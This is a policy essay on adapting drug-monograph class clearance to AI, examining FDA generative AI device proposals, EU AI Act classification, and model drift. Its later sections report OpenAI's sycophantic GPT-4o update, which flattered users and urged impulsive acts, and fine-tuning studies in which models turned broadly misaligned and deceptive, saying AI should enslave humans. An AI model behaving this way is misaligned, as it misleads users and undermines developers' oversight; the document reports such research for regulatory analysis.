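The first stage is benchmarking, which means standard tests that don't involve patients. Innolitics lists ten elements. Three concern safety: whether the software recognises an emergency, whether it stays within its task when users try to divert it, and whether it indicates when it is uncertain. Others cover medical knowledge, questioning a patient, calculating doses and communicating clearly. The FDA would also want to know whether the software answers consistently when somebody rephrases a question, and whether it works equally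 well for patients with different accents or levels of literacy. Software that carries out tasks by itself would face an additional test, which includes checking that it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. Excessive caution, such as sending every patient to hospital, also counts as failure.

The next stage is clinical confirmation, because a good score may not carry over to a clinic. This could be as simple as running the software on old cases, or it could involve running it silently alongside real care, using actors as patients, having clinicians judge its answers in real cases, or doing a full prospective study. The FDA says not every product would need a full prospective study.

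Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA is considering whether to compare the software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. Digital Health Insights doubts that an "average clinician" standard would fit easily with legal liability or reassure patients. That objection has some merit, but the standard is more realistic than comparing software with a perfect doctor. WSGR notes that the FDA also asks whether software should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise have received, which may be a delayed appointment or none. The case for IDx-DR implicitly rested on that comparison.

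The FDA is interested in published tests that many companies could share, and WSGR reports that it asks whether outside organisations could keep test sets secret and run part of the examination. Shared testing of this kind is what an AI monograph would most need. But Hall Render describes an approach in which each company would still propose its own scoring rules and pass marks in advance. The FDA would have most of a monograph if it instead wrote one set of pass marks for each use.

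Lenz (2026), a device specialist writing for FDA Law Blog, argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that pass marks should follow from a statement of what the product must do, and that the agency doesn't explain how to write one for software that varies in its output and may keep changing. She also suspects that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are new names for the testing that device makers already do. Her point about missing requirements is a good argument for starting with narrow uses, because it's fairly easy to say what a retinal screening program must do and very hard to say it for a general medical assistant.

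### Watching products after release

In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls the willingness to accept more uncertainty a notable theme. The company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after every significant change, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and check whether performance declines as patients or the underlying model change. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and who would check those systems.

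Innolitics strongly favors trading study before release for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software in one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted and spreads the cost over years when the product is earning money. It proposed this trade to an FDA advisory committee in 2024 and has clients who would benefit from it. The argument is strong for errors that a reviewer can see in the output, but much weaker for rare and serious ones, because monitoring detects those only after the first patients have been harmed.

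The FDA may not go through with this trade. Lenz cites older guidance in which the device centre said that data gathered after release could sometimes fill gaps in the earlier evidence, but she reports that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She thinks some of the monitoring may need new legal powers. A monograph for AI would need them too, above all the power to withdraw a clearance when a company stops sending in results. Without that power, AI products would stay on sale while everyone waited for evidence, as Category III drugs did.

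### A master file and a cleared ingredient

Most generative AI devices will be built on another company's model, and that company may not tell device makers how it trained the model or when it will change the model. The FDA has suggested a foundation model master file. A model's developer would send the agency confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the developer's permission. The file might describe the model's design, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients and its safeguards, and it might include a promise to give notice of updates.

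The FDA has long used such files for drugs and devices. In an interview with MedTech Dive that appears in Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea to a gel capsule maker's file. The company doesn't want to give its customers the recipe, but the FDA needs it to judge the drugs inside the capsules.

A model with a master file would differ from an active ingredient in a monograph, though many products would share both. The FDA has judged the ingredient and published its decision, including the doses and uses covered. A master file contains information but no such decision. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing one would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

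A master file also differs from a monograph in who controls its use. Any company may rely on the monograph to put calcium carbonate in an antacid, and no supplier can prevent it. The owner of a master file decides who may refer to it, so a frontier developer could help its own medical products and refuse a rival's. Master files are also confidential, so outsiders could not check what a developer had told the FDA about its model, whereas critics could examine most of the drug panels' evidence.

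A master file would still let FDA reviewers study a model's training data and known weaknesses once, even if fifty companies built products on it. But filing would be voluntary. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as Innolitics quotes it, and asks what would change that. Innolitics hopes that developers will see a good file as a selling point. A monograph could give them a stronger incentive by making a current master file for the model a condition for every product built on it. A developer that wanted hospital customers would then have to file one, and the monograph could also require the developer to let any conforming company refer to the file.

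### Comments from doctors, business and academics

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 submissions, with widely varying advice. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation, a position compatible with nearly any version of the grid. Provider groups were more direct about responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies accountable for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

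In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the grid to guide risk management and evidence gathering. It opposes letting the grid become an unofficial classification system that decides a product's route to market. It also finds the line between giving information and directing action too vague, and wants objective criteria with worked examples. Without them, it argues, companies will describe similar products differently and reviewers will have no common standard. The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries, where a small change in wording brings a much heavier regulatory burden and companies design products to avoid crossing the line rather than to address the risk. A monograph would have the same problem, since a product either conforms or it doesn't. The drug system has coped with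 this by making the boundaries very specific, down to the milligram.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency". It wants the FDA to test how software performs on defined tasks, without implying that it has general, human-like ability. By contrast, David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel argued in 2024 that device rules are a poor fit for generative AI and that regulators might treat it more like a clinician, with training, examination and supervision. Oscar Freyer and colleagues similarly argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that existing rules, which are built around products with a narrow and fixed purpose, fit AI agents badly. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the FDA's paper draws on several studies that favour approaches based on how clinicians are credentialed.

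The academics have a point about the device rules, but a medical licence works because examiners can assume a great deal about people. A young doctor who calculates doses correctly will almost certainly also know not to invent a test result, so examiners needn't test for that separately. Software can calculate doses correctly and still invent a test result. Until researchers know which abilities go together in AI systems, the Chamber's task-by-task approach is safer. It is also much closer to a monograph, because a licence would have the FDA vouch for a system in general, which the agency has never done for a drug.

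## How the EU AI Act sorts AI uses in advance

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, lets companies sell most AI systems without meeting any special conditions and attaches duties to a published list of uses. American device law, by contrast, bans new kinds of medical AI until the FDA permits them. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring; places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses; requires that people be told they are dealing with AI when they use some other systems; and sets no rules for the rest.

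If EU lawmakers overlook a harmful use of AI, companies can therefore go on selling systems for it until somebody changes the list. A gap in a drug monograph has the opposite effect, because a company must file an application before it can sell an ingredient for a harmless use that the FDA's experts overlooked. The European default is probably better for a technology with thousands of mostly harmless uses. For the uses on the list, though, the Act works much like a monograph. Once the duties apply, a company can't lawfully sell a system that fails the requirements, but it usually needs nobody's approval to sell one that meets them.

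### A tool that ranks applicants

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk through product safety law or through a list called Annex III. The first route requires the system to be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The European Commission explains that the product must also require assessment by an outside body. Retinal screening software would normally be high-risk under this route.

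Annex III lists high-risk AI uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) stress that the annex covers only the specific uses named within each area. Clinic note-taking isn't one of them, so an AI note-taker would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

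Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a company sells a tool that compares CVs with a job description and gives the recruiter a "top 5". Annex III lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, so the tool is high-risk, even though the recruiter can overrule the ranking. The Commission reasons that recruiters would use the ranking as a main input, and that it could rank candidates of one gender, or candidates with disabilities, lower.

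Human oversight is one of the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, and adding it doesn't remove a system from that class. American device law gives more weight to human review, at least for software that advises doctors.

### When a listed tool can escape

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that does no more than one of four things. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns or deviations in past decisions but not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review, or prepare for a later assessment. The Commission reads all four narrowly because the exemption is meant for tools that don't materially influence a decision.

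Suppose a recruiter lists a job's tasks and required qualifications, and an AI system turns them into a job description. Under the draft guidelines, this is a narrow procedural task, so the system is not high-risk. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who can get the job. A system that writes the description and then scores CVs against it is also high-risk. All three systems could run on the same AI model and look much alike to the recruiter.

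Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a procedural task, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is not, because it involves a judgement. A company also can't split a ranking tool into modules and claim an exemption for each, because the Commission looks at what the modules do together. The FDA's antacid monograph controls mixtures for a similar reason.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption at all. Under EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. The rule fits the exemption's purpose, because a profile already contains a judgement that is likely to influence the person making the decision,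 while a tool that only files documents leaves the judgement to somebody else. The CV ranker predicts how well each applicant fits the job, so its maker couldn't get it exempted by calling the ranking "preparatory".

The rule also protects people other than applicants. The Commission describes a system that looks for hiring decisions outside an employer's usual pattern. The system could qualify for an exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

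The provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, simplified the registration but kept it. These requirements are much stricter than the American rule for food ingredients. But a provider that concludes its system was never on the Annex III list doesn't have to register it. The Commission considers software that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements to be outside the list. A company that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to argue that its tool falls outside Annex III instead of claiming an exemption.

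### Showing that a system conforms

The maker of the CV ranker must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. For most Annex III uses, the maker checks its own system against these requirements, declares that it conforms, and registers it. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III uses that can involve an outside assessment body, and even their makers may check their own systems if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Systems on the product route follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves an outside body.

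Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and, if satisfied, cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a high-risk system that follows a cited standard meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"), as the Commission explains in its request. A company may meet the requirements in some other way, but it then has to show that it meets them.

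This is the part of the Act that most resembles a monograph, although an authority can still rebut the presumption for a particular product.

The standards bodies are also less open than the FDA was about the evidence its panels used. They work by consensus in technical committees, and the public usually has to buy the finished documents. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to act on this (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An AI regulator that let standards bodies write the conditions would need to make them publish at least as much as the FDA did.

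### One standard so far

As of late 2026, companies can rely on only one harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and described its requirements for a provider's quality management system. Such a system is the set of procedures a company uses to design, test and monitor its products. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. It applies to every sector and sets no accuracy level for a CV ranker. The Act therefore has a counterpart to the FDA's rules for running a drug factory, but none yet to a monograph.

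The other standards are well behind schedule. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. As of October 2026, they were still developing every standard except EN 18286.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published its draft on 19 May, fifteen weeks late. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It appears not to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies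 need something to plan around, much as American drug makers relied on monographs that were still tentative. By late July, Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, was already calling the draft the reference text for every classification decision.

The duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for systems on the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons lawmakers gave were delays in the standards and in setting up the national authorities and assessment arrangements needed to apply the rules.

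If a system is already on the market when the duties begin, its provider can keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. American drug law once protected old products in a similar way, and the EU exemption could create the same problem. A company that leaves a mediocre CV ranker alone may avoid the requirements indefinitely, while a competitor that rebuilds its ranker to reduce bias has to meet them all.

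### Writing the rules before the tests

EU lawmakers were able to decide which AI uses deserved attention. Their list, Annex III, has been law since 2024, and the 2026 amendments kept it but postponed the obligations attached to it. Lawmakers chose these uses by judging what is at stake when a system goes wrong, and they didn't need trial data to see that a bad hiring tool can keep somebody from getting a job. Specifying what a good hiring tool must do has proved much harder. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the rest to standards, most of which don't exist.

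Late appointments of national authorities and the slowness of committees that work by consensus contributed to the delay, but the size of the task probably mattered more than either these or missing evidence. The antacid panel wrote conditions for one class of products, whereas the Commission asked for standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality and human oversight that would serve every high-risk use. Such a standard can require the maker of a CV ranker to measure the ranker's errors, but it probably can't set an acceptable error rate that also makes sense for a border control system. The FDA's special controls for medical AI also don't set acceptable error rates, even though each set covers only one type of device.

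An AI monograph should therefore start with one narrow use for which experts can name a test and a pass mark. Its duties could begin a fixed time after the regulator publishes the conditions, so that no company has to comply with a rule before knowing what it requires. In November 2025, the Commission similarly proposed that the high-risk duties begin after it had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, but no later than the present dates. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. A latest start date is important because without one, companies would benefit from every delay, as the sellers of Category III drugs did. If the conditions weren't ready by that date, the law could require individual review for that use until they were.

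The EU's fixed dates had an advantage over the American procedure because the EU had to amend its law in public when the work fell behind. The FDA could leave a monograph unfinished for decades without anyone having to vote for the delay.

The European Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year. It can add or remove uses, or change the exemptions, through a delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law. Any use it adds must fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. If AI created a serious problem outside those areas, such as in companion apps for lonely people, the Commission would need new legislation to make that use high-risk.

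### Why the Act also regulates models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. Parliament says the Act now regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Classifying by intended purpose works well for a CV ranker, but a frontier model has no single purpose to classify. The guidelines deal with part of this problem. If a company presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't prevent this if the company's own examples show the system ranking applicants. A software firm that turns a general assistant into a CV ranker takes on the provider's duties.

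The firm may still be unable to carry them out, because it didn't train the model and may know little about its training data or past failures. The Act therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The FDA's proposed master file would serve a similar purpose, but developers could choose whether to submit one.

Some dangers also do not depend on a product's stated purpose. A developer's terms could exclude every use in Annex III, and its model could still help somebody attack a power grid. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate and reduce such dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, some of which concern the company more than the model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility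 allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. These duties are the same whether customers use the model to write poems or to screen job applicants.

The rules for general-purpose models are even less like a monograph than the rules for uses. Developers can rely on the code of practice to show that they comply, but it gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested any harmonised standards for these models, and nobody has written conditions that would clear a frontier model in advance.

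Even the Act's newest ban depends on more than a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, such as "nudification" apps. According to the European Union, it also covers a general image generator if such results are foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent them. Lawmakers started from a list of uses but found that they also had to consider how a system could be misused. An AI monograph for note-taking would leave such misuse to other rules, because the model inside a cleared note-taker would still be available to other customers for other purposes.

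## Whether a class of AI uses stays the same long enough

Calcium carbonate is the same substance now as when the antacid panel reviewed it in 1972, so the panel's findings still apply to tablets made today. Findings about AI could go out of date in two ways. A company may change a product but keep its name, and then nobody can be sure that the old evidence still applies to it. A regulator may also work so slowly that companies have moved to other models before it publishes anything.

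### What counts as the same product

Carpenter and Ezell list an identifiable unit among the conditions that make FDA-style approval possible. For drugs, the unit is the molecule, even more than the company that makes it, and the law helps define it through categories such as "new molecular entity". With AI, companies all along the distribution chain can change a system's risks, and it is unclear which changes create a new unit that needs a new decision. Conversely, a developer might train a new model with almost the same design and data as an old one, and a regulator could reasonably treat the two as the same. When somebody reports a fault in one system, the regulator also has to know which other systems are similar enough to share it.

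An AI product can change while its model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists prompts, safeguards, document search, access to tools and the computing budget among the things a provider can alter without changing the model. If a company told its AI note-taker to write shorter notes, the product might begin to leave out allergies, even though the model was the same one that had passed the tests. The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

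A product's name is not a reliable sign that the model behind it has stayed the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine developers. Seven published safety measurements, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the safety report. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so some individual scores may be debatable, but one person's judgement is less likely to explain a count of zero out of nine.

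A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Some difference between two tests is random, however. In an earlier study, when researchers repeated questions to the same version of a model, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4.

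Unannounced changes may be less frequent than these cases suggest. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) for more than four months. The researchers detected 37 changes, or roughly one per endpoint every 20 months. At that rate, a regulator with 100 cleared products, each on its own endpoint, would still face about five changes a month. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might have expected to be the most stable.

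### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

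A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what the company thinks happened. During training, the model receives scores for its answers and learns to give the kind that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

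Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests, with generally good results, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the test results and the users' response.

If a monograph had existed for AI companions, this version of GPT-4o might have passed every test in it. A rule based on customer satisfaction would have done no better, because customer ratings had helped cause the flattery. Updates were also frequent. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a regulator that wanted to approve each one would have had about ten weeks per decision. Flattery matters less in a note-taker than in a companion, but a note-taker that flatters doctors might record the diagnosis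 a doctor seems to favour instead of what the patient said.

### What fine-tuning can change

Companies often adapt a general model to a job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also began to give disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended, while the original GPT-4o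 gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more capable GPT-4.1.

The researchers then changed the training examples to find the cause. Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The harm therefore seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions, not from the code itself.

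A maker of clinic notes would presumably fine-tune on good notes, which are more like the harmless control data than the insecure code. The effect could still arise by accident, since other researchers have produced it with bad medical advice. But Betley and colleagues cite work in which it appeared only when bad examples made up at least 75% of the training data, and a few faulty notes in a large collection would be a far smaller share.

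The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this kind of damage. They then tested eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items. For each behaviour they measured how much of the remaining room for getting worse the model had used up:

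shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% would score 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for one Qwen model to 0.565 for a Ministral model, with no clear relation to model size. The Qwen result may partly reflect the training method, which changed fewer parts of that model. A regulator could hardly write a general rule that fine-tuning on a given number of examples counts as a minor change, because the same examples left one model almost unchanged and made another misbehave much more.

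When the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero. However, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training even when the data contains nothing harmful, and that most well-meaning developers probably don't know this. They also found that safety scores varied a surprising amount when they made trivial changes to the set-up, which may explain some of the disagreement.

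Evidence from medicine is mixed too. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared models with versions fine-tuned for medicine and found no significant safety benefit overall. One medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than the models it came from, while three others were less safe, so a company can't assume that a "medical" version of a cleared model is at least as safe as the original.

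Inspecting the training data would not be enough to establish how a system behaves either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, describes an experiment in which researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, so somebody has to test the finished system.

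Developers may eventually be able to prevent some of this damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity behind the broad misbehaviour. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%, but editing the weights afterwards did not remove it. A company renting a closed model can't block the pattern itself because it lacks access to the model's internal workings.

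### Progress during one monograph order

The FDA's order on the sunscreen ingredient bemotrizinol took 625 days. When the manufacturer filed its request in September 2024, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been out for about three months. Anthropic retired that model on 28 October 2025, more than six weeks before the FDA published its proposed order.

AI abilities changed greatly in about 18 months, roughly two months less than the sunscreen order took. *ARC-AGI-2* (François Chollet and colleagues, May 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the abstract reasoning test of the same name. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

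AI models improved even faster at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range in every completed run. The range had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, if an expert panel had begun studying in April what AI agents can do to a network, its findings would have been badly out of date by the end of December.

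Published evidence also goes out of date quickly. Drug panels ordinarily relied on published studies, and an AI panel that did the same would often be reading about models close to retirement. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 medical papers that used a named language model. Where the model had a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. At that median, a panel that started work on the day a paper came out and took 625 days would finish almost three months after the model was retired. A third of the papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after its retirement.

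### Changes that matter to a cleared use

Most of this progress has little to do with how well an AI system drafts clinic notes. A model that solves more puzzles may leave out just as many allergies. A model that is better at breaking into networks is more dangerous in the wrong hands, but that skill doesn't make its notes worse. The task of drafting a note barely changes, so a monograph about it could stay useful through many new models, provided its conditions described the task and the errors that matter rather than a particular piece of software.

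The changes that matter are often routine. Replacing the speech recogniser could introduce wrong drug names, and new instructions could shorten the wrong part of the note. Some providers store a model's weights with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, which can affect its answers. Letting the note-taker place orders in the patient's record would make it a different product, even if its notes stayed the same. A faster server should make no difference, nor should a new colour scheme, unless it hides warnings that doctors are supposed to read.

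Systems that give advice can also become outdated as medical knowledge changes. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a patient with advanced thyroid cancer. A model using an old guideline could recommend a scan and delay the choice of treatment. New medical knowledge affects a note-taker less because it mostly records what people said, but it could still incorrectly transcribe the name of a drug that came on the market after its training.

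Progress can also make the pass mark outdated. Calcium carbonate doesn't get better at neutralising acid, but AI note-takers will probably improve a good deal. A limit of one serious error in 200 notes might be demanding when a panel sets it, but very lax two years later if most products then make one in 2,000. The old finding would still be true, but it would let a poor product keep official approval long after much safer ones had become available.

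### How long a finding must last

A simple formula shows how long a finding has to stay valid to be worth its cost. Suppose a regulator spends P on a finding that lasts t years, and K new products a year rely on it. Reviewing each product individually would have cost c more than checking that it conforms. Let q be the share of products that are unsafe and that individual review would have stopped, and h the harm that each of these causes. The total saving is then:

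saving = K × t × (c − q × h) − P

In an example with invented numbers, the finding costs $2 million and each individual review costs $100,000. One product in a hundred is unsafe in a way that review would have caught, and each unsafe product does $2 million of harm. Class clearance then saves $100,000 per product in review costs but adds $20,000 in expected harm, for a net saving of $80,000. The finding pays for itself in three months with 100 products a year and in 2.5 years with ten.

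Class clearance therefore suits markets with many products, where a finding can be worthwhile even if it doesn't last long, and uses where mistakes do relatively little harm. If the harm from each unsafe product were $10 million instead of $2 million, the expected harm would cancel the saving, and the regulator would never recover its $2 million however long the finding lasted. Real values of q and h would be hard to estimate, and harm to patients can't simply be weighed against reviewers' salaries.

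The formula starts counting when the regulator publishes its finding, so a finding about a model is useless if it takes longer to produce than the model lasts. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Wolfrath and colleagues list its retirement date as 11 December 2026, about 490 days later. A 625-day review that began on the release day would have ended in April 2027, more than four months after the model's retirement. In the ten-product market, even an instant finding about GPT-5 would have lost money, because the model's whole life was shorter than the 2.5 years needed to break even.

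### Fixing the version

One remedy is to require a company to keep using the exact version it tested. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on how American regulators certify aircraft types, would give each approved frontier model a deployment card with its legal conditions of use, plus instructions for keeping it safe. Aircraft makers may build the same type for decades, so they have plenty of time to recoup the cost of certifying it.

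Tracking changes to a model is technically manageable. Abraham and Bucknall report that Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents. Any change to the contents produces a different code, and customers can keep using old versions. A monograph could require something similar. Outsiders can also monitor for changes. With the method used in the 189-endpoint study, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint. Each check requests a single token (a word or part of a word) and examines the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives.

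But most companies rent their models, and the developer decides when the rental ends. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4 on 14 April 2026 and retired it on 15 June, 62 days later. Anthropic generally promises to keep a model available for about a year after release. According to the tracking site endoflife.date, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models. It could therefore keep an old model running for hospitals if somebody gave it enough incentive. A company can also run its own copy of an open-weight model for as long as it likes, though it may have to do without the most capable models.

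A fixed version also keeps its faults and falls behind medical practice. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) warns that models without regular updates can apply outdated diagnostic criteria or miss a new disease, as a system from before 2020 would have missed COVID-19. Letting a model look up current guidelines helps, but those guidelines then become part of the product, and they change too. Fixing the version works best as a way to control updates, with the company staying on one version until it has tested the next.

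### Test results instead of model names

A monograph would work better if it stated what a finished system must achieve and let companies use any model that meets that standard, because a list of approved models would need constant amendment. This mostly deals with the problem of speed, since a new model would need a new test but not a new order. In the formula, t would then depend on how long the test stayed useful instead of how long a developer kept one model on sale.

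The antacid monograph, however, has a list of ingredients as well as a performance test, and people had swallowed those ingredients for years before the panel met. That experience gave some protection against harms that a laboratory test could not reveal. A new AI model has no such history. An AI monograph would have only the test, so the test would have to cover more. The GPT-4o episode shows what can happen when nobody has thought to test for a particular fault.

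A monograph should set a separate limit for each serious type of error, because models with the same overall score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on a popular eight-question test of misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. With separate limits, good spelling could not offset invented allergies when an AI note-taker is assessed.

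The regulator would also need permission to test. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study have terms of service that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it by restricting competing uses. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for testing in the public interest, and an AI statute could make such terms unenforceable against anyone testing a cleared product.

To make up for the missing experience, a new version could go first to a few clinics, where doctors would check every note against the recording for a few weeks. This trial would have to measure errors, since OpenAI's trial with a small group of users failed partly because it measured whether people liked the model.

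### Expiry and retesting

An expiry date forces the regulator to reconsider its tests and pass marks, which retesting individual products does not. The date should depend on how many companies use the monograph. With the invented numbers above, a three-year monograph saves $22 million if 100 products a year rely on it, but only $400,000 if ten do. A one-year monograph saves $6 million with 100 products and loses $1.2 million with ten. Yearly renewal could therefore be worthwhile for a popular use such as note-taking, especially as updating a test should cost less than writing the first one. For a rare use, individual review may be better.

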